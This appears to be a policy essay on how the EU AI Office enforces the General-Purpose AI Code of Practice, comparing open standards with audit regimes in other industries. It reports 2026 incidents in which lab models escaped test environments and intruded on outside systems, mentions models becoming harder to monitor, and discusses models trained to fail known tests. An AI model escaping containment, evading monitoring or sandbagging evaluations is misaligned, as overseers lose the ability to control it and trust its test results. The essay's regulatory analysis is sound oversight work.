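The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On 7 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. According to the Commission, the scientific panel that advises it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models.

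Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient and sent both formal requests for information. The Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

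Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

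People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The companies could answer that Article 55 does not apply to a model until it is on the market. If the Commission opens a case on these grounds, the companies' risk assessments and test environments will probably matter more than whether their incident reports arrived within five days.

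## Who decides what "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean

Proving that a provider assessed its risks badly is harder than proving that it missed a five-day deadline, because the Code mostly calls for assessments and safeguards that are "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art". The provider interprets these words first, and the AI Office can then disagree. If the Commission fines the provider, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

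### The definitions

The glossary in the European Commission's published text defines three related terms. The counts below include "appropriately" but exclude headings, the recitals and the glossary.

| Term | Definition | Uses in the commitments and measures | Uses in the appendices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk | 30 | 15 |
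| State of the art | "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which must exceed best practice | 10 | 4 |
| Best practice | What providers accept as the methods "that best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time" | 1 | 0 |

A method is "appropriate" if it suits its purpose, whether it is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Suppose every company screens its models for biological risk with multiple-choice questions that cannot show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. That screening is arguably not appropriate, even though every company uses it.

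"State of the art" is a more demanding standard than "appropriate", and the Code mostly applies it to measuring danger. Safety frameworks, model evaluations, risk models and risk estimates must all be state-of-the-art, and all four uses of the term in the appendices concern tests. Risk tiers, safety margins, safeguards against misuse and protections against theft need only be appropriate. A provider may therefore have to use the most advanced methods to find out how dangerous its model is, but not to make it safer.

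Recital (a) narrows this gap by having signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A model that fails basic biology questions might not need an elaborate laboratory study, while one that outscores experts probably would. But recitals only guide interpretation, and "often" allows exceptions.

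### Best practice as what providers accept

The definition of best practice is circular because the companies that must meet it also decide what it is. Suppose ten companies build models with systemic risk, and all of them regard 50 hours of simulated attacks as the best check on a model's safeguards. Best practice is then 50 hours. If commercial pressure later leads them all to decide that 10 hours is enough, best practice falls to 10 hours, even though the safeguards are no stronger.

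The wording gives some protection against this. A method is best practice only if providers accept that it works best, so their use of it is not enough. If a company's engineers wrote that 50 hours would find more flaws, the AI Office could cite their notes as evidence that ten hours is not best practice. The definition also covers all providers of models with systemic risk, so the opinion of a company that refused to sign the Code counts too. It does not specify how many providers must agree.

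"State of the art" partly avoids this circularity because it covers research as well as company practice. If a university team publishes a better way to find flaws in safeguards, that method could become the state of the art before any provider adopts it. However, the Code does not name anyone to decide what counts as state of the art. Under recital (f), more efficient alternatives should also be recognised as advances in the state of the art if a provider can show that they are at least as safe or secure.

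Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, if they rely on it to comply. They do not have to keep these reasons in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks for them, which makes it easier to improve a weak explanation afterwards. Providers must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

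In recital (i), signatories accept that every commitment and measure, including any open terms, must be read "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". If a provider and the AI Office disagree about whether a cheap test is appropriate, the provider cannot rely on cost or industry habit alone, though it could still cite recital (c), which calls for effort in proportion to the risk. Recital (i) also requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the AI Office can narrow an open term without rewriting the Code.

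### Measure 8.1 and its checklist

Measure 8.1 covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and it shows how an open duty can become more specific. A provider must "clearly define responsibilities" across all levels of the organisation, in a way that suits its structure and complexity. That alone is a process requirement, but the measure also describes a particular structure, and a provider that adopts it is presumed to comply.

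| Responsibility | Structure that earns the presumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body | How often it meets and what it can block |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research | How they divide the work among managers |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Whether this executive can stop a release |
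| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent | How much outside assurance the company needs |

An outsider could check most of the middle column against an organisation chart. A company that organises itself differently loses the presumption but can still comply. Smaller companies can meet lighter conditions, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

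The presumption also contains a term open to interpretation. Providers must adopt the structure "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the condition on assurance uses "appropriate" twice more. A provider might argue that less than the list describes is appropriate for its model, while the AI Office might argue that a company with the right job titles needs more.

The report on Commitment 8 that DG CNECT published on 28 October 2026 tries to settle such questions. It interprets the measure by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. From this, it derives priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

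The report also compares the measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries. This partly avoids the glossary's circular definition, in which only AI providers' views determine best practice. If other industries keep risk monitoring separate from product development, an AI company cannot easily dismiss the idea as untested.

A checklist makes the structure easier to verify, but it cannot show whether a chief risk officer has any influence. Measure 8.2 may matter more, because it requires "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible for risk, but it sets no amounts and has no presumption. The report's legal weight is also unclear. It is presented as an answer to a research question, so a provider could dispute whether it counts as AI Office guidance under recital (i).

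### What an ISO auditor checks

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, because ISO does not certify companies itself. A national accreditation body has usually assessed the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems.

The first audit normally has two stages. Auditors read the company's documents to see whether its management system is ready for a full audit, then interview staff and examine records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before renewal.

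The auditors check the company against the standard and against its own policies and objectives. Suppose a developer's policy is to review every model for possible misuse before release. If the auditors picked ten of its 40 releases and found that two had no review, they would record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. If the policy covered only "major" models, and the developer classified just three of the 40 as major, the same records might pass.

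The auditors could still question a definition of "major" that made the company's risk assessments inconsistent. It would be harder for them to object that a consistent policy tolerated too much danger. The company usually has to correct a serious nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one, a plan to fix it may be enough. At worst, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate. The company chooses and pays the certification body, so it can also switch to another one.

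### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can go further than an auditor because it does not have to judge the company against its own objectives. Article 55 of the AI Act applies whatever the company has promised, and the Office can test the model directly.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | AI Office and Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the supervisor? | The company | EU law |
| What do they check against? | The standard and the company's own policies and objectives | The AI Act, with the Code as the main benchmark for signatories |
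| What evidence can they get? | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Documents and information (Article 91) |
| Can they test the model? | Not normally | Yes (Article 92) |
| What can they require? | Correction of nonconformities | Compliance measures and safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) |
| What is the strongest sanction? | Loss of the certificate | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

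The Act limits these powers. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board first, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand further safeguards under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

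Before making such a demand, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. This could turn a threshold that a company wrote for itself, and could normally revise, into a fixed legal duty.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. It can impose these fines without deciding what "appropriate" means.

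### The first requests and the people behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

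Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have worked out whether their models qualify as general-purpose and pose systemic risk. Mätzler also infers that providers should have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Such requests also let the Office obtain the justifications that providers must keep under Measure 10.1.

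The Office can also get information from sources other than the companies it oversees. It has opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a whistleblower tool. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

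*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for this work had 36 staff when enforcement began. In their statement on the European Commission's text, the Code's chairs had supported a safety unit of 100 people and a team of 200 for the AI Act as a whole. If the rules on systemic risk cover 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs assumed, the unit has about two to seven staff per provider. They would have to read each company's framework and Model Reports, follow up incidents and perhaps run their own tests.

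The chairs wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. That would make it hard for the office to prove that a provider's method had fallen behind the state of the art. The chairs recommended a foresight unit, higher pay and faster recruitment, citing the UK AI Security Institute's success in hiring from leading AI companies. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

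### How open terms become narrower

The AI Office can make the Code's terms more precise by amending the text, issuing guidance or helping signatories agree on an interpretation. A decision against a company could also settle what a term means, but the Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

Amending the code would be the clearest way to define these terms, but it needs the companies' cooperation. In its FAQ, the European Commission commits the AI Office to reviewing the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories would then be invited to sign the updated version. A company that disliked a new definition could decline, so an amendment would reopen some of the bargaining that preceded publication.

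The original AI Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, which might have helped it apply the Code's definitions to companies that did not sign. The Digital Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Article 55 uses the phrase "state of the art", but the Act's list of definitions does not include it. A court could therefore interpret the phrase differently for a company that has not signed the Code.

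Guidance does not need signatures, and the AI Office has started to use it for outside evaluators, who must be "adequately qualified" and independent under Appendix 3.5. On 15 July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its responses on 21 October.

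The Code leaves open how much an evaluator may earn from the company whose model it tests, and scores for financial independence could help settle this. But the report gives only the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. A provider that follows them has a good defence if the Office later challenges its choice of evaluator, though ignoring them does not necessarily breach the Code.

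The Signatory Taskforce is the main forum for discussing interpretation with the companies. The AI Office announced it on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* reports that most signatories have joined. The taskforce discussed specific measures on safety, systemic risk and copyright at its fourth meeting, on 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

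These discussions could help an inexperienced provider learn what its competitors do. They could also make the definition of best practice more circular, because if the companies in the Taskforce agree that a method is good enough, they can later cite that agreement as evidence that providers accept it. The AI Office chairs the meetings and can object, but the other members are the companies it supervises. The workshop on evaluators was different because the Office chose the participants for their experience in evaluating models and their thinking on AI governance.

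### Judging companies by criteria they wrote

Supporters of supervised discretion can argue that, because AI changes quickly, a fixed test can become outdated, while a duty to use the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve. Flexible wording may also have made more demanding requirements possible at the start. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond current industry practice. Whether it does depends partly on how strictly the AI Office interprets the open terms.

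Critics reply that the AI Office cannot easily fault a company under criteria the Office did not set. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Companies also judge what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and can present these judgements as purely technical.

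One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. It scores 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 53% if the company leaves them out. If a risk tier started at 60%, only the first method would place the model in it.

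OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it. Another company could choose a different method and report a lower score for the same behaviour. Appendix 3.4 of the Code partly addresses this by requiring enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable, but it does not specify how to score the refusals that remain.

Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a related criticism in an open letter. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use every available sanction if necessary. The letter's supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

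The AI Office can still find such companies in breach. A provider can break its own criteria, and Measure 4.1 requires it to justify them as well as apply them. Even a provider that fully follows its own framework can breach Article 55. The Office also receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can compare them. If four companies set their cyber tier at a score between 25% and 35% on similar tests and a fifth sets it at 80%, the Office can ask the fifth to explain the difference.

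Comparing the companies would not help if all five chose 80%. The AI Office would then need outside research or its own evaluation to show that the tier was too high, and its small staff matters most here. It would also have to persuade a court that the companies' shared view was wrong, in a field where experts often disagree. The critics are therefore right about the hardest cases, in which the whole industry has accepted too much risk.

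Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each provider would have to record its decision at every point and explain the principles behind it. Companies could still score refusals differently, but the Office would know where to look for the difference and could challenge their reasons. Lena does not propose fixed safety standards, and thinks they may be the wrong target for such a fast-moving technology.

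## Choosing and writing a rule that changes what developers do

Governments and trade associations have long regulated factories with rules like the one Martino Lena proposes, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Pollution plans and the chemical industry

Fourteen US states adopted laws in the 1990s that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether these laws worked. Plants covered by the laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less waste.

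The result is notable because some of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans. Factories may have found savings while planning, since a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. Companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that Massachusetts companies negotiated the planning law to prevent a ban on a broad range of chemicals.

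The evidence has limits. Factories reported their own releases, and a fall in total weight does not always mean a similar fall in harm.

A voluntary programme with similar rules was less effective. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any for falling short.

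In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the study does not show that joining made companies worse. But they found no evidence in any of their tests that members improved faster.

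The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully report large improvements that Responsible Care did not cause. The same problem would arise if an AI company that signed the Code pointed to its better safety tests as proof that the Code works.

Both the state laws and Responsible Care let companies set their own targets, but the laws were compulsory, and Massachusetts also required certified plans. Responsible Care required no outside check at the time. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in the result.

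They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association later moved in this direction by requiring outside certification from 2003, according to Coglianese and Nash. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes also have a forum for revising their rules.

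### Certified management systems

ISO 14001, the consensus standard for environmental management, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. Both have the same basic structure and let an organisation set its own objectives. More than 300,000 organisations held ISO 14001 certificates by the mid-2010s, which gave researchers many cases to study.

*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies published between 1996 and 2015. The table shows how many studies looked at each outcome and what share of those found an improvement.

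| Outcome | Studies | Share that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental law | 14 | 100% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

These percentages count studies and do not show how large the improvements were. They are also probably too favourable, because 81% of the studies measured environmental effects by asking people for their views, and only 14% used databases of actual emissions. Among the studies that specified who answered, about three-quarters included environmental managers, who often run the system being judged.

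Studies with harder data have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash cite research in which car assembly plants with environmental management systems released at least as much toxic material as plants without them. British sites with such systems kept better records and trained more workers but had no fewer accidents. But ISO 14001-certified facilities in the US tended to reduce harmful air emissions more than other facilities did.

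Some companies may seek a certificate mainly for appearances. Ferron Vilchez (2016) found that, among 1,961 manufacturing facilities, those with more symbolic environmental behaviour were more likely to adopt ISO 14001.

The best evidence in favour of certification comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a management standard for health and safety at work. They matched certified US workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injury rates changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%.

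Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. The study's method reduces this problem but cannot rule out every hidden difference between certified and uncertified workplaces.

Workplace injuries are a favourable case for a process rule because they happen often enough for managers to learn from them and they cost the employer money. The worst harms from advanced AI would be rare, and most would fall on people outside the company.

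### The PIP breast implants

An audited quality system can fail to prevent an unsafe product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade, although the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited its quality system as part of the procedure for selling the implants in the EU.

Doctors began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, according to *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*, but the French regulator did not act until 2010. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* explains that the ruptures led to more frequent factory inspections, which revealed the silicone. Failures in patients, rather than the routine audits, exposed the problem.

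Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone it was using. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because TÜV had made regular announced visits and had no reason to suspect PIP, according to Palmer and Campbell's *Defective medical devices* (2017).

The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled, in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), that such auditors had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or check business records. They had to take "all the steps necessary" only if evidence suggested that a product might not comply.

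Palmer and Campbell call this reasoning somewhat circular, because the auditor still decides which steps are necessary. An auditor who never looks at the product or the invoices is also unlikely to find the evidence that would require a closer look. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation narrowed this discretion by requiring at least one unannounced visit every five years, during which the auditors must test samples of the product.

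Process rules seem to work best when companies benefit from the improvements they find and outsiders can measure the results. They work badly when a company gains by cutting corners and nobody examines the product. AI developers have some reason to prevent accidents, which can damage their reputations, but they also gain from releasing models quickly. An auditor who reads a developer's safety policy without testing its models would be much like TÜV Rheinland, which audited a breast implant maker's quality system without testing the implants.

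### What AI companies' certificates cover

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to a 2026 article by the think tank CEPA. The certificates held by AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations.

Two of the names on the list are cloud-computing businesses, and CEPA does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced models. A customer would need to read each certificate's scope to know whether it covers the teams that train and test those models.

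OpenAI and Anthropic are on the list, although their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. This shows that a certificate is weak evidence of how safely a company conducts its most dangerous tests. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because the certificates may not cover those test environments.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to link either ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or the Code to a change in how companies test or release models. Such a study would be difficult because the Code covers only a handful of companies, whereas Bennear had thousands of plants to compare. All six certificate holders that CEPA names, or their parent companies, have also signed the Code, so it would be hard to separate the effects of certification from those of the Code.

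Researchers could instead track a few things the Code makes measurable, such as how many days outside evaluators get with each new model. The available figures do not yet show a trend, because those for 2025 and 2026 come from different companies.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, predicted that by mid-2026 the Code would visibly lead companies to cover the same basic list of risks and describe the scenarios behind their thresholds more systematically. The record so far is mixed, given the gaps in outside testing and the weakened promises to pause development.

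### The case against specific rules

Specific rules have weaknesses too. A test written into a rule can become useless within 18 months, as the history of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, suggests. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

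Scores on a hacking test could rise as they did on ARC-AGI-2, though ARC-AGI-2 does not measure danger. Suppose a 2025 rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the hacking test. At first the rule would affect nobody. By late 2026 it would apply to the leading models, but their scores would be near 100%, so the test could no longer show which of them was more dangerous.

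A checklist can also discourage people from using their own judgement. A company that must run 40 listed tests has less reason to look for a danger that none of them covers. King and Lenox warn that joining an industry standard can serve as insurance, because after an accident a company can argue that it followed accepted practice. A shared standard can also make careful and careless companies look alike.

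The greatest danger is that a rule makes everyone pursue the wrong measure. King and Lenox measured toxic emissions by dividing the weight of each chemical released by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. On that scale, a factory that released 10,000 pounds of the alcohol and 10 pounds of arsenic a year would score 12. If a rule required it to halve the total weight of its emissions, it could comply by reducing only the alcohol, and its score would fall to about 11, or by 8%. Eliminating the arsenic would reduce the score by 83% but barely change the total weight.

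AI tests may have a similar flaw if they examine only the model. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the people and organisations that use it. A model might pass every test in a laboratory and still cause harm after a company connects it to a hospital's computers and gives staff no way to stop it. This is an argument against relying on technical tests of any kind, whether the duty to test is vague or precise.

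Campos thinks the Code's layered structure partly solves the problem of wrong measures. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, so a company cannot easily defend a test result that meets the measure but defeats its purpose. But this works only if the AI Office has the staff and evidence to enforce the broader commitment.

Developers can also change flexible rules when it is convenient. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from the definition of one of its security levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspects the company had also found the original protection harder to achieve than expected. If an outside body had set the requirement, Anthropic could not have changed it alone.

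The case against specific requirements is strongest for test questions, scores and technical safeguards, because these depend on what models can do. It is much weaker for deadlines, access to evidence and the independence of evaluators. For example, a requirement to report incidents within five days remains just as useful when models improve.

### Beginning with principles

Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply these principles and quickly build their own expertise. As knowledge grows, regulators would probably replace some principles with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a set protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities.

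The proposal rests on three assumptions: people understand the risks poorly, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. These assumptions are more convincing for some duties than for others. Nobody knows the best way to test whether a model could manipulate a whole population, but regulators already know how to set a deadline for reporting an accident. Schuett and colleagues accept that the right level of detail can differ between requirements, so governments can make some rules specific before others.

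Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, later helped draft the Code. The Code resembles the first stage of this plan, with some specific rules already added. The supervision is less developed because the AI Office's safety unit is small, and without close supervision, starting with principles mostly means letting companies decide.

Moving from principles to rules may also be hard, because companies will have built their procedures around the looser version. A law could deal with this by setting the conditions for change in advance. For example, once three developers have each given outside evaluators 20 business days with a model, that period could become the minimum for everyone. But after two developers had done so, others might give evaluators less time to avoid triggering the requirement.

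Another option is Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, in which traditional standards bodies handle management rules and faster organisations handle new tests. This would fit the evidence from other industries, where management systems helped companies organise their work but did not replace checks on the product.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that standards bodies maintain a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model would need several more basic skills before it could secretly work against its developer, and testers could look for those first. Companies would refer to the list in their safety policies instead of defining their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start the work while the standards bodies consulted more widely.

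The Code does not require companies' thresholds to be comparable, and a shared list would make them easier to compare. But models can gain several of the listed skills while a standards body is still drafting. If the industry group's first version remained in use for years, companies would in effect have written their own thresholds.

### Three ways to rewrite one clause

The sentence "A developer must conduct appropriate external testing" does not specify who tests the model, for how long or what they look for. The table illustrates these choices with three possible replacements. All the numbers and the testing specification are invented.

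| Type of rule | Text | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "Before release, two independent evaluators must each run the 200 tasks in Annex 1 ten times on the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The regulator must receive their reports at least five business days before release." | Anyone with access to the test records |
| Default with justified deviation | "Before release, two independent evaluators must each have 20 business days to test the model for each severe risk. The developer may use another method if it shows the regulator that the method is at least as likely to find dangerous capabilities." | An ordinary auditor can check the default, but only experts can judge an alternative |
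| Externally updated specification | "Independent evaluators must test the model under the edition of the Testing Specification in force 60 days before release. The national AI security institute must update it every six months and replace any test on which a released model scores above 80%." | Evaluators can check the method, and the public can check whether the institute updates it on time |

The fixed rule produces 4,000 test runs, which an official with no knowledge of AI could count. But a developer could comply without improving safety if it trained its model to fail the 200 tasks in the annex. The model would look harmless even if it could still carry out similar attacks not on the list. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but then outsiders could not judge whether the tasks were any good. The annex would also need amending whenever the tasks became too easy.

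The default lets the test questions change and allows for better methods, but exceptions can become routine. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year and test each model for four risks, for a total of 160 evaluations. If they ask to use another method in a tenth of these cases, and each request takes an expert five days to review, the regulator needs 80 working days. If they ask every time, it needs 800 days, which is nearly four people working full time for a year.

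A developer could take advantage of this by submitting a long justification for a cheaper test shortly before release. If the developer can go ahead when the regulator does not reply in time, a busy regulator will approve weak tests by accident. Applying the default until the regulator replies may delay a better method, but it seems preferable for safety testing because the developer can always avoid the delay by following the default.

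The updated specification deals best with tests that go out of date, but it gives developers an incentive to release models early. If the institute publishes a harder edition on 1 September 2028, the new tests apply to models released on or after 31 October. A developer planning a release on 6 November could move it to 30 October and use the old tests. A shorter transition would reduce this problem but give evaluators less time to prepare.

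Companies could also try to influence the institute. They have much of the relevant expertise and would probably supply many of the people who write the tests. The institute would need to have its own technical staff, publish its reasons for each change and set rules on conflicts of interest. Even then, an updated test could still measure danger poorly, because the 80% limit ensures only that the institute replaces tests that have become too easy.

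None of the three versions requires the developer to act on the results, which is a more basic gap. A company could pay for excellent tests, send alarming reports to the regulator and release the model anyway. In the EU, the Code's separate rule on unacceptable risk might prevent this, but the company would still judge the risk by its own criteria.

A better clause could combine parts of all three and add a consequence:

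> "Two independent evaluators must each have at least 20 business days with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards. They must use the current Testing Specification and spend at least 80 further hours on tests they choose. They may replace a test in the specification if they explain why another is better. If either evaluator finds that the model exceeds a danger threshold in the specification, the developer may not release it until both have tried and failed to get around its safeguards."

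This version specifies the time and access, which should remain useful as models improve. It leaves the tests and thresholds to a body that can update them, and lets the evaluators, not the developer, depart from them. The 80 hours of unscripted testing make it harder to prepare a model for a known list of questions.

A developer could still hire evaluators who were unlikely to find much, so the clause would need a rule on who selects and pays them. The clause also applies only before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without any outside test. Replacing "release" with "use outside the team that tests it" would close this gap, but it would delay the company's own research by at least four weeks for each new model.
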